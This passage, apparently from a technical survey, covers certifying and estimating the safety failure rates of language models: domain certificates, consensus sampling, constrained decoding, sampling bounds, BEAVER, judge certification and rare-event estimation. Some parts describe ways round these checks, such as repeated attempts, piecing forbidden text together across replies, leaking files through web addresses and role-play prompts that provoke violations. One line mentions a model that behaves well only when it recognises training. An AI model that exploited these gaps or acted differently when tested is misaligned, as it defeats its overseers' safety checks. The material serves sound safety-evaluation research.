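A negative number means the bound is higher than the main model's ordinary probability, so the main model would satisfy it without help, at least on that prompt. To get the bound below that probability for nine in ten forbidden answers, the system had to refuse about a fifth of the permitted ones. Allowing up to five tries roughly halved the wrong refusals at thresholds above 2 and raised the bound only fivefold. Extra tries help only if the main model's answers vary between tries.

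An operator would normally fix ε first and then see how much the system's performance drops. For medical questions, ε = 10⁻⁵ with one try meant refusing 15 per cent of the permitted answers. On PubMedQA, a test built from medical research papers, the main model alone answered 73.4 per cent of the questions correctly. When Emde and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the system also accepted the written answer supplied with the test, the score fell to 66.7 per cent at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7 per cent at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. For the operator who wanted ε = 10⁻⁹, the score would be close to the lower figure.

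Results were much worse on the medical questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The score was 37.1 per cent at ε = 1, a bound that every model meets, and 14.1 per cent at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The guide was trained on research questions, and many exam answers were unlike its training text. The permitted domain is therefore text that resembles the guide's training data, which may be much narrower than "medicine".

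Using the guide alone would avoid the main model's risks, but small models perform poorly. In a toy number-sorting task, a small model trained only on that task produced valid output in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with 91 to 93 per cent for the larger general model.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, instead build the guide from a general model with a billion parameters. They train it to raise the probability of 20,000 permitted answers and lower that of 20,000 forbidden ones. They report tighter bounds and better rejection than VALID for two of their four versions. One of the two replaces the guide's probability with a classifier's score for the whole answer. The theorem still applies, because its proof needs only a positive score that doesn't depend on the prompt. But a pretrained guide has already been trained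 on text about tax fraud and explosives, so whether it gives such text low scores depends on how well the extra training covers those topics.

### A bound on each answer is not a bound on all of them

A domain certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer, but an operator cares about the probability of getting any of them. A poison recipe with 100 places where either of two words would do has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, versions. A model that answered every prompt with a version chosen at random would write each one with probability about 10⁻³⁰. It would satisfy a domain certificate with ε = 10⁻²⁸ and still give out the recipe every time. The once-a-year calculation therefore works for one answer, or for a short list if the operator divides ε by the number of answers on it, but not for every answer on a subject.

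In principle the bounds can be added up. For forbidden answers of N tokens, VALID's bounds give

P(M writes a forbidden answer of N tokens | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · T · (the guide's total probability of writing one).

For 20 tokens at 2 bits per token, the bound multiplies the guide's total probability of writing forbidden text by about 10¹². For 200 tokens the factor is about 10¹²⁰, so that probability would have to be below 10⁻¹²⁰ for the bound to rule out anything, which no test could establish. Emde and colleagues do not compute the total, because the forbidden set F is too large to list and too vague to describe exactly.

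A threshold that didn't grow with length would remove the problem, but in the worked example it would also reject long permitted answers. The ratio for the permitted answer doubles with every token, so a fixed threshold of 20 bits would accept it at 20 tokens and reject any longer answer of the same kind. VALID's per-token threshold allows long answers but doesn't usefully limit the total.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do limit the total, by using several models and assuming that some number s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the procedure picks a model at random and has it write an answer. It then computes the probability that every model gives this answer, and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of them all. After R rounds without success, it abstains.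 The chance that one round returns a given answer works out as exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average among the safe models. Adding this up over any set of unsafe answers gives

risk ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models).

If two of three models are safe, each with a risk of one in a million, four rounds give a risk of at most four in a million, even when someone hostile built the third model. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the answer.

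The formula holds for every prompt, but the bound it gives depends on the prompt, because the safe models receive that prompt too. If an attack works on all the models, their risk rises and so does the bound. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to be more useful against a flaw planted in one model than against such attacks. The method also needs the safe models to give similar probabilities to the same answers, and for long texts this overlap can be so small that the procedure nearly always abstains.

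They tested the procedure on images, with one of three sources hiding an invented credit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts it never returned a picture with a hidden number, and it abstained 37 per cent of the time with one round and never with four. With only 30 prompts, the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12 per cent.

Closeness to a safe model can also guarantee less than it appears to. VALID adapts its rejection rule from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), whose definition requires a model trained on a copyrighted work to stay close to one that never had access to it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet this definition and still let users obtain word-for-word copies.

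### Who decides what is forbidden

Nobody can list every answer in F, so Emde and colleagues compute ε as the highest bound among a sample of forbidden answers. An answer outside the sample may have a higher bound, and an attacker will look for such answers.

The choice of sample also takes judgement. In the computer science experiment, some posts were just repeated phrases, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia", and both models gave these the highest probabilities. Emde and colleagues therefore report the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum. In the medical experiment, they removed answers such as "10 million people every year", which could be about a disease or about geography. These choices are reasonable, but a whole-domain guarantee was meant to avoid this kind of decision. Even though the guarantee covers every prompt, the developer still has to decide which answers matter.

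Some harmful answers look just like permitted ones. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about how often to file tax returns but a bad one if the question is about showering, and the guide scores both the same because it receives only the answer. Emde and colleagues add that the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud but can't stop it from recommending the wrong dose.

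An attacker can also try many times. If ε is 10⁻⁵, 100,000 attempts could produce the worst answer in the sample up to once on average. The bound also covers each reply separately, so it doesn't prevent someone from assembling a forbidden text from several replies that each pass.

Domain certification suits a system with one narrow job, but the most widely used language models are general assistants. Their permitted domain includes chemistry homework, crime novels and computer code, so a guide that scores all of this well will probably score much forbidden text well too. If the guide in the worked example gave the forbidden answer 0.04 per token instead of 0.01, that answer's ratio would be 1.3 bits, compared with 1.0 for the permitted answer. A threshold of 2 would accept both, and any threshold between 1.0 and 1.3 would refuse many permitted answers that were slightly unusual.

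### Limits outside the model

A developer can also restrict what the rest of the system accepts from the model. In constrained decoding, software sets the probability of every token that would break a required format to zero before the model's next token is drawn. For example, a medical triage service can be limited to four codes: emergency, see a doctor today, routine appointment or self-care. The total probability of all other outputs, such as tax advice, is then exactly zero whatever the prompt. The proof concerns only a short conventional program, not a network with billions of parameters.

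An attacker or an ordinary mistake can still make the model choose the wrong one of the four codes, such as "self-care" for a heart attack. If the developer adds a free-text notes field, the model can write anything there, including the tax advice.

Limits on tools work in the same way. A language model connected to other software acts by requesting operations, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, and the software can reject them. If the software never issues a refund above £50, that limit holds for every prompt, however unreliable the model is. But a manipulated model could request 100 refunds of £50, so the operator also needs a limit on the total. An assistant that may only read files and fetch web pages could still leak a private file by putting its contents into the web address it requests. The guarantee covers only the operations that the developer thought to restrict, and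 an attacker can still misuse each of these within its limits.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a stricter boundary between the model and the software that relies on it. The model produces data in a declared form, and a separate layer uses Lean, a programming language with a small, trusted core for checking proofs, to check proofs about the data. A certificate is valid only if Lean accepts it and its only assumptions are three standard logical ones and those it declares. The declared assumptions may include the judgement of a person or another machine-learning model. For example, a certificate might show that every claim in a summary has support, assuming that a classifier matched the claims to their sources correctly. If a prompt can mislead the classifier, the conclusion can be false even though the proof is valid.

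Other methods give weaker guarantees about free text. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a model that detects unsafe text to steer the main model's choice of tokens. Its bounds on risk hold with high probability for a particular configuration and under stated assumptions, but not for every prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of harmful output for one given prompt.

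A developer of a general assistant that writes free text can't rely on a narrow guide or a fixed format. The remaining option is to give up on a guarantee for every prompt and measure how often the model fails on prompts from a stated source.

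## Bounding the failure rate by sampling inputs

Suppose the developer of a general assistant draws 3,000 prompts at random from a stated source, such as last month's requests, checks every answer and finds no failures. The assistant may still fail on other prompts, so the test can't support a claim about every input. It can support a claim about all but a small fraction of them:

with 95 per cent confidence, P(failure on an input from D) ≤ u.

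D is now a probability distribution over inputs, and u is a limit that depends on the number of samples.

### The binomial bound

Let p be the true failure rate. If the samples are independent, each passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit u is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

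If p is above u, the chance of seeing no failures, and so wrongly concluding that p is at most u, is less than 5 per cent. This is the simplest case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. When k samples fail, the upper limit becomes the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5 per cent chance. One failure raises it to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Many published results also give a lower limit and split the 5 per cent between the two, which makes the upper limit slightly higher.

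For 3,000 clean samples, u is about 0.1 per cent. At 10 million queries a day, that still allows 10,000 failures a day. Stricter limits need many more samples:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples, 95% confidence | Clean samples, 99% confidence | Failures still possible at 10 million queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 100 a day |
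| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 1 every 100 days |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the input domain or the model, so the method works for language models that no verifier can handle. It is less practical for rare failures. A service with 10 million queries a day would take 300 days to collect three billion, and someone would have to check every answer. Because unlikely failures can require a prohibitive number of samples, Mangal and colleagues suggest combining sampling with mathematical analysis of the network. Special methods can also estimate rarer failures from fewer samples.

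### Failing inputs and failing neighbours

A failure rate counts the inputs that a model gets wrong. Because an attacker may alter an input, a developer may also want to know how many inputs have at least one failing neighbour. Li and colleagues define this risk as

R = P over x from D [some x′ within distance r of x fails].

If x′ counts as a failure whenever the network does not give it the correct label of x, then R is the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs that the network labels correctly but that lie within r of its decision boundary. For example, if a digit reader misreads 0.5 per cent of digits and correctly reads another 30 per cent that lie within r of its decision boundary, its failure rate is 0.5 per cent but R is 30.5 per cent.

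The binomial bound applies to both quantities, but bounding R takes far more work. One run of the network shows whether an input fails, whereas ruling out a failing neighbour requires a proof about the whole neighbourhood. If a verifier completes that proof for all 3,000 digits in a random sample, then R is at most about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Any digit that the verifier can't settle must count as a failure, even if an attack finds no failing neighbour, because a better attack might find one.

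*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) instead bounds the chance that random noise changes the answer for one given image. It encloses the winning class's lead between two linear functions of the noise, whose probabilities can be calculated from a formula without sampling. In small networks, the noise it could certify with 99.99 per cent probability was up to 79 per cent larger than the change it could certify against every attack.

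Random noise is much weaker than an attack. Suppose the lead is the sum of all 784 pixel values, and each pixel changes by 0.1. An attacker who lowers every pixel reduces the lead by 78.4. If each pixel instead moves up or down at random, the lead changes by more than 8.4 only about three times in a thousand.

### A program as the distribution

Every bound of this kind needs a distribution to sample from. The simplest makes every pixel array equally likely, but Li and colleagues reject it because its samples would be noise. A developer could draw three billion such arrays without getting a single digit, so the resulting failure-rate bound of one in a billion would hold even for a network that misread every digit.

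They also reject sampling from the region that the network assigns to a class. That region may cross the true boundary between classes, and the test should examine, among other things, where the network's boundary lies.

Instead they use a probabilistic program, which makes a series of random choices, some of which depend on earlier ones, and returns an input of the requested class. For a handwritten character, the program might choose the number of strokes, then the shape of each stroke, then where the strokes join. Fitting the program to real examples sets the probabilities. An expert can build knowledge of the subject into the program's structure, and the program generates new samples quickly.

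Ordinary networks have failing neighbours near many inputs, so Li and colleagues relax the requirement with two thresholds. The local threshold t is the share of an input's neighbours that may fail. The acceptable error ρ is an allowance on top of R*, the lowest risk the network could reach. The condition is

P over x from D [more than a share t of the neighbours of x fail] ≤ R* + ρ.

R* is the network's ordinary error rate, or zero if the test only requires the answer to stay the same.

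They tested a network that recognises handwritten characters, using a program that generates characters like those in the Omniglot collection. For each of 800 characters, they ran the network on 200 random neighbours and computed the average lead and its standard deviation. If the leads follow a normal distribution, an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 imply that about 3 neighbours in 10 million fail. They then used a slower method designed to estimate the probability of rare events on 60 of the characters, and adjusted the other estimates to match.

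| Share of neighbours allowed to fail (t) | Characters within the limit, % |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁵ | 95.0 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰ | 86.4 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 73.5 |

The calculation took under two hours on a desktop computer. Checking 100,000 neighbours of each character directly took slightly longer, covered only 25 characters, and gave no information about the two stricter limits.

These percentages are estimates, not proven bounds, because they depend on the normal distribution and the adjustment. Even if every local estimate were exact, the standard inequality that Li and colleagues cite would leave a margin of about 5 percentage points with 800 characters.

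Even the strictest limit, one failure in 10¹⁵, allows a huge number of failing images. If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, an image of a character can have about 10¹⁰⁹⁶ neighbours, so up to about 10¹⁰⁸¹ of them could fail. Li and colleagues justify this tolerance on the grounds that defences that add random noise to the network or its input can make attacks less effective when failing neighbours are rare, but without such a defence an attacker needs to find only one.

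### Distributions of prompts

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for writing distributions over prompts. The developer stores facts or concepts as linked points in a graph. The program picks points at random, follows their links, and puts the result into a template. To test medical knowledge, for example, it can pick a drug, a disease the drug treats and a disease that makes the drug dangerous, then ask which drug treats the first disease but must be avoided in patients with the second. Each prompt is a fresh draw, so the samples are independent. A separate judge function marks each answer, and Lumos computes the Clopper-Pearson limits.

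They used Lumos to test two small vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on simulated road scenes. The program chose the objects and the weather, a simulator drew the picture, and the model answered a yes-or-no question about it. With 200 scenes per test, the 95 per cent intervals for the share of correct answers were:

| Question | Correct answer | Model | Clear weather, % | Heavy rain, % |
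|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Always yes | LLaVA | 89 to 96 | 50 to 62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Always yes | Qwen2-VL | 78 to 88 | 3 to 10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Yes if there is a barrier | LLaVA | 19 to 30 | 58 to 71 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Yes if there is a barrier | Qwen2-VL | 49 to 61 | 79 to 90 |
| Does a building block the route? | Always no | LLaVA | 58 to 73 | 48 to 63 |
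| Does a building block the route? | Always no | Qwen2-VL | 76 to 88 | 81 to 91 |

The right turn was always clear, so Qwen2-VL's mistake in the rain was to advise against a safe turn, although the summary of the Lumos paper describes its answers as unsafe. High scores on the right-turn and building questions show little, because a model could score 100 per cent by always answering yes to the first and no to the second. The braking question is a better test because its answer varies. In one braking scene, LLaVA answered that the road was clear when a barrier stood in front of the car.

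Two of the intervals, LLaVA's for right turns in the rain and Qwen2-VL's for braking in clear weather, are narrower than 200 samples should give, so the sample sizes may have differed. With that many samples, an interval centred on 56 per cent should run from about 49 to 63 per cent.

### Fixed bounds for each prompt

A language model can answer the same prompt safely on one run and dangerously on the next. Checking one answer per prompt measures the average failure rate but doesn't show which prompts are dangerous. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) therefore bounds the probability that the answer to each prompt obeys a given rule.

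The program BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers. At each step, it takes the most probable unfinished answer and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. It checks each complete answer against the rule. The total probability of the answers that pass is a lower bound on the chance that the model obeys the rule, and one minus the total probability of those that fail is an upper bound.

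In BEAVER's toy example, a user asks for a command that lists files, and the rule forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or touch the password file. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has confirmed acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.58 and a deletion command with probability 0.09. The remaining 0.33 is unresolved, so the chance of an acceptable answer is between 58 and 91 per cent. The bounds involve no random sampling and remain true if the program stops early.

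Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the upper bound on the model's chance of following the rule is below 90 per cent, safe if the lower bound is at least 90 per cent, and open otherwise. They drew 300 prompts for each of three tasks and applied the Clopper-Pearson method to the number of risky ones. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with instructions meant to provoke a violation. The model had to complete an email address without giving one from the Enron company's emails, continue a piece of code without matching known insecure patterns, and finish an offensive sentence without producing text that a classifier scored as toxic.

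| Model | Email: risky share at least, % | Code: risky share at least, % | Toxic text: risky share at least, % | Toxic text: open prompts, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 29.0 | 13.8 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6 | 33.4 | 90.3 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2 | 34.4 | 83.0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5 | 27.1 | 25.8 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5 | 45.9 | 89.5 | 20 |

These lower limits can show that a model is dangerous, but showing that it is safe requires an upper limit, and the open prompts make the upper limit much looser. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, 54 prompts were risky and 142 were proved safe. Counting every prompt not proved safe as risky gives an upper limit of about 58 per cent, so the true share of risky prompts lies between 14 and 58 per cent.

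BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks, with 32 prompts running at once. It certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on the toxicity task as a method that adds up the probabilities of randomly drawn answers, with fewer runs of the model. But it needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of possible answers grows rapidly with length.

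Before they answer, reasoning models write a chain of thought that is far too long for BEAVER to explore. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts and bounded the short answer that followed each chain. For one reasoning model, nine of the ten coding prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. The certificate for such a model has to account for randomness in the chains as well as in the prompts.

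The result also depends on the settings for choosing tokens. Chaudhary and colleagues combined an earlier version of BEAVER with ten sets of 50 privacy prompts. For Qwen3-4B, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of keeping an address private averaged 52 and 76 per cent, so they claim that the model has at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing one. When they drew one answer per prompt with the default settings, the interval for keeping an address private was 94 to 99 per cent. BEAVER uses the model's raw probabilities, while default settings often make unlikely tokens rarer or remove them. The raw figure matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can change their settings.

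### Certifying a judge on the data that tuned it

Automatic tests of free-text answers often rely on a judge, a model that decides whether another model's answer is safe. A developer can bound the judge's error rate by comparing its decisions with correct labels on a random sample of answers. The binomial bound assumes that the developer fixed the judge before drawing the sample. If the developer also used those answers to tune the judge, its error rate on them is likely to be lower than its true error rate.

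The usual remedy is to set some examples aside. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use all the examples for both purposes and add a penalty for how much the tuning could have adapted to them. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose tuning chooses one of K possible judges. To be safe whichever one it chooses, divide the 5 per cent chance of error equally among them. For a judge that makes no mistakes on n examples, the limit becomes

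u ≈ (3 + ln K) / n.

If the tuned changes take b bits to write down, there are 2ᵇ possible judges, and ln K is about 0.69b.

LoRA-GT therefore keeps the changes extremely small. In its smallest form, it learns one number for each layer of an existing safety model and rounds it to −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. For a model with 32 layers, this takes 64 bits for the numbers and 16 for the scale. With 792 examples and no mistakes, the simplified limit on the failure rate is about 7 per cent, and the full formula gives about 8 per cent. The billions of numbers in the original model add nothing to the penalty, provided that model was fixed independently of the examples.

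Lamb and colleagues tested five safety models on four benchmarks with between 792 and 300,567 examples. LoRA-GT gave the lowest certified error in every case. LoRA, the ordinary form of the same tuning method, takes at least 800,000 bits even on the largest benchmark, which makes ln K greater than the number of examples and the guarantee vacuous. On that benchmark, LoRA-GT's certified error was between 16.9 and 22.6 per cent, but its measured error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

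With 300,567 examples, though, a developer could set aside 3,000 for a binomial test and still have 99 per cent left for tuning. That test would work for any judge, including the more accurate LoRA version. The new method is more useful when labelled examples are scarce, but then its penalty is also largest. Even the best certificate on the largest benchmark allows a judge to be wrong on one answer in six. It also counts missed harm and false alarms together, so an operator can't learn from it how many dangerous answers get past the judge.

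The guarantee holds only while the judged model, its settings, its instructions and the source of prompts stay the same. An assessor should also find out whether the safety model's original training included the benchmark, which is hard to rule out when the benchmark is public.

### Checking a certificate

The result depends heavily on who chooses the input distribution. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer to 5 per cent of questions about medicine doses, and these questions make up 2 per cent of the distribution. These errors add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which can look acceptable even though patients are getting wrong doses. The assessor should ask for separate limits on the groups of inputs where failure does most harm. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1 per cent for each group takes 3,000 samples from that group with no failures.

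The BEAVER email test uses a narrow distribution of 50 requests, each with 200 variations of a single role-play instruction. Checking all 10,000 prompts at the reported 0.4 seconds each would take a little over an hour and remove the sampling error. The assessor would still have to judge whether attackers would use similar prompts. Even a distribution taken from real requests goes out of date when users change what they ask.

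A sample can also contain fewer independent observations than inputs. The 300 email prompts are independent draws from the 10,000, so the limits are valid for that collection. But the prompts reuse the same 50 requests. If the model's behaviour depends mainly on the request, the test provides only about 50 independent observations of how it would treat new requests. Even with no failures, 50 observations can only limit the failure rate to 5.8 per cent. Similar problems arise when a developer samples several messages from one conversation or many pictures from one drive.

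The calculated limit on the failure rate also depends on how accurately the judge recognises failures. If a judge misses half of all failures, the true limit is twice the calculated one. The developer can correct for this only by having people check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. False alarms make the calculated limit too high. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of good answers will flag about 30 out of 3,000 even if the model never fails. People can review those 30, but this won't find the failures the judge missed. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates depend on the judge's accuracy and leave the improvement of judges to others.

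Finally, the assessor needs to know when the developer computed the bound. A model that fails on one query in a thousand has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 3,000 samples without a failure. If the developer makes 20 such versions and tests each on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, and reporting only that version would make the certificate misleading. Reusing the same 3,000 samples and fixing each failure as it appears is worse, because the model will eventually pass regardless of how it behaves on other inputs. The developer should fix the model, the settings, the judge and the number of samples before drawing a new test set, and should report every test.

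## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

If a model answers 3,000 random prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be one in 10,000 or one in 10 billion. At 10 million queries a day, the first rate would produce about 1,000 failures a day and the second about one every three years.

Researchers have tried to learn more about such rates by estimating them, forecasting them from a small test, and proving bounds on them. Estimates and forecasts can be too high or too low, and forecasts also assume that a trend continues. A proven bound is always true, but it may be too loose to be useful.

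### Estimates from importance sampling

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem its general form. For a model M, a distribution D over inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the output, the task is to estimate

P over x from D [C(M(x)) is true]

when this probability is too small for random sampling to find. They call it low probability estimation, and they studied a case simple enough to check. The model always writes its highest-scoring token, and the event is that one particular token comes top. The inputs are strings of tokens, nearly all drawn independently, such as random English words or hexadecimal digits.

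Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to find the true probabilities of its output tokens, and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution D′ that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change:

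P over x from D [x fails] = average over x from D′ of w(x) · (1 if x fails, 0 if not),

where w(x) is the probability of x under D divided by its probability under D′. Suppose a model fails only when the last two tokens are both "zx", and each token is "zx" one time in a thousand. The failure rate is one in a million. If D′ makes each of the two tokens "zx" half the time, a quarter of the samples fail. Each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million, and a quarter of that is the correct one in a million. A few dozen samples are enough for a good estimate.

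The difficulty is finding a good D′. One method raises the probability of each token according to how much it tends to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target score, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

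Neither method works if it never finds a failing input, because the estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No practical search can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Their other two methods therefore don't search for failures. One splits the model's last internal vector for each sample into two parts, one of them along a direction that favours the target token. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and counts how often the target token scores highest. This is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. The other method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

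Both importance-sampling methods gave better estimates than the recombination method, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. These results come from tiny models, and Wu and Hilton point out that a simple filter could block the event being estimated. The harmful behaviour that worries developers usually takes many tokens.

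Wu and Hilton also suggest that a developer could estimate the chance of a catastrophic output under a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might meet. This would come close to a whole-domain guarantee, and might expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a training environment. But a single prompt of 1,000 tokens could have a probability near 10⁻⁴⁷⁰¹ under such a distribution, and the experiments covered probabilities no lower than 10⁻⁹.

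### Estimates from splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If s(x) measures how close an input comes to failing, and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are rising levels of which the last is failure itself, then

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_(K−1)).

With 1,000 inputs, the procedure is:

1. Draw the inputs at random and compute the score of each.
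2. Set the next level so that the best 100 reach it, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, then move each copy by small random changes. The moves must follow the original distribution, and the program rejects any move that takes a copy below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the inputs fail.
5. Multiply the shares together.

If five rounds each keep a tenth of their inputs, and 300 of the last 1,000 inputs fail, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million. This takes 6,000 inputs across six groups, plus the computation for the moves, whereas plain sampling would need a million inputs to find three failures. If the moves are too short, the copies stay close to a few survivors and the estimate becomes unreliable.

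Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. Small moves are hard to make in text, so they moved the model's last internal vector instead. They scored each vector by the target token's lead over the best other token, which reaches zero when the target becomes the model's top choice. They also fitted a distribution to vectors from real inputs and kept the moves consistent with it. The embedding gap remains, since some vectors the method reaches may not correspond to any text.

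Parulekar and Liu also judged the methods differently. Wu and Hilton's measure of error penalises a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu's measure stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

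The ranking of the methods depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. With roughly equal penalties for underestimates and overestimates, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, recombination beat splitting, because its errors are mostly overestimates. A developer who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm might therefore choose the less accurate method. The true values are also uncertain. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences, so the standard error is about 48 per cent. Parulekar and Liu state that their method estimates risk and does not certify safety.

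Splitting can also work on commercial models, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) showed in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They use a fixed calculation to turn a short list of random numbers into a prompt, choosing each token by its position in another model's vector space. Splitting then changes the numbers. They scored answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by length, since very long answers waste computing time. They report probabilities for severe cases from as few as 200 evaluations.

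However, the calculation doesn't require the tokens to form a sentence, and the probabilities changed substantially with the model that supplied the vectors. Eshra and colleagues describe these probabilities as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. Researchers can use them to compare models on the same strange prompts.

A model can also fail at random on a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to this case. It alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, draws answers from that version, and reweights them to match the original model's probabilities. With 500 answers, this method can estimate failure probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would contain no failure 95 per cent of the time. The method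 misses any kind of failure that the unsafe version never produces.

Importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures during testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe, as they could be for a system that acts in the world. Forecasting, by contrast, can begin before any failure has occurred.

### Forecasts from the highest scores

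*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn answer to it shows a given behaviour. A query that fails to extract dangerous instructions in one attempt may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. A test that records only whether the one attempt succeeded treats this query the same as a harmless one.

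Elicitation probabilities give three measures of risk in use: the highest probability among all the queries, the share of queries above some threshold, and the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour. The last can be high even when no query is dangerous by itself. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

To forecast these quantities, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

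s = −ln(−ln p),

which is about −2.2 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one half. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a·s + b.

The slope a is negative. Among n queries, about one should score above the level at which this share is 1/n, so the forecast for the highest score is

s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share above a high level shrinks exponentially as the level rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume this shape. They support the assumption by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and check it against data, but have no proof that it applies.

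They tested the forecasts on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions. The tested models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would output one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to compute.

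From 900 queries, 86 per cent of the forecasts for 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings for the highest elicitation probability, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 per cent of the time. Averaging the reported errors over deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries gives:

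| Queries in the test | Average error, line through the ten highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | factor of 105 | factor of 256 |
| 200 | factor of 50 | factor of 251 |
| 500 | factor of 43 | factor of 223 |
| 1,000 | factor of 22 | factor of 212 |

Since 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, an average error this large implies that the other 28 per cent missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average, if both figures cover the same forecasts. Many of these misses probably matter little, because the probabilities are tiny and the average difference between forecast and truth was below 0.02. But a developer who needs to know whether a rate is one in a million or one in a billion can't rely on a single forecast.

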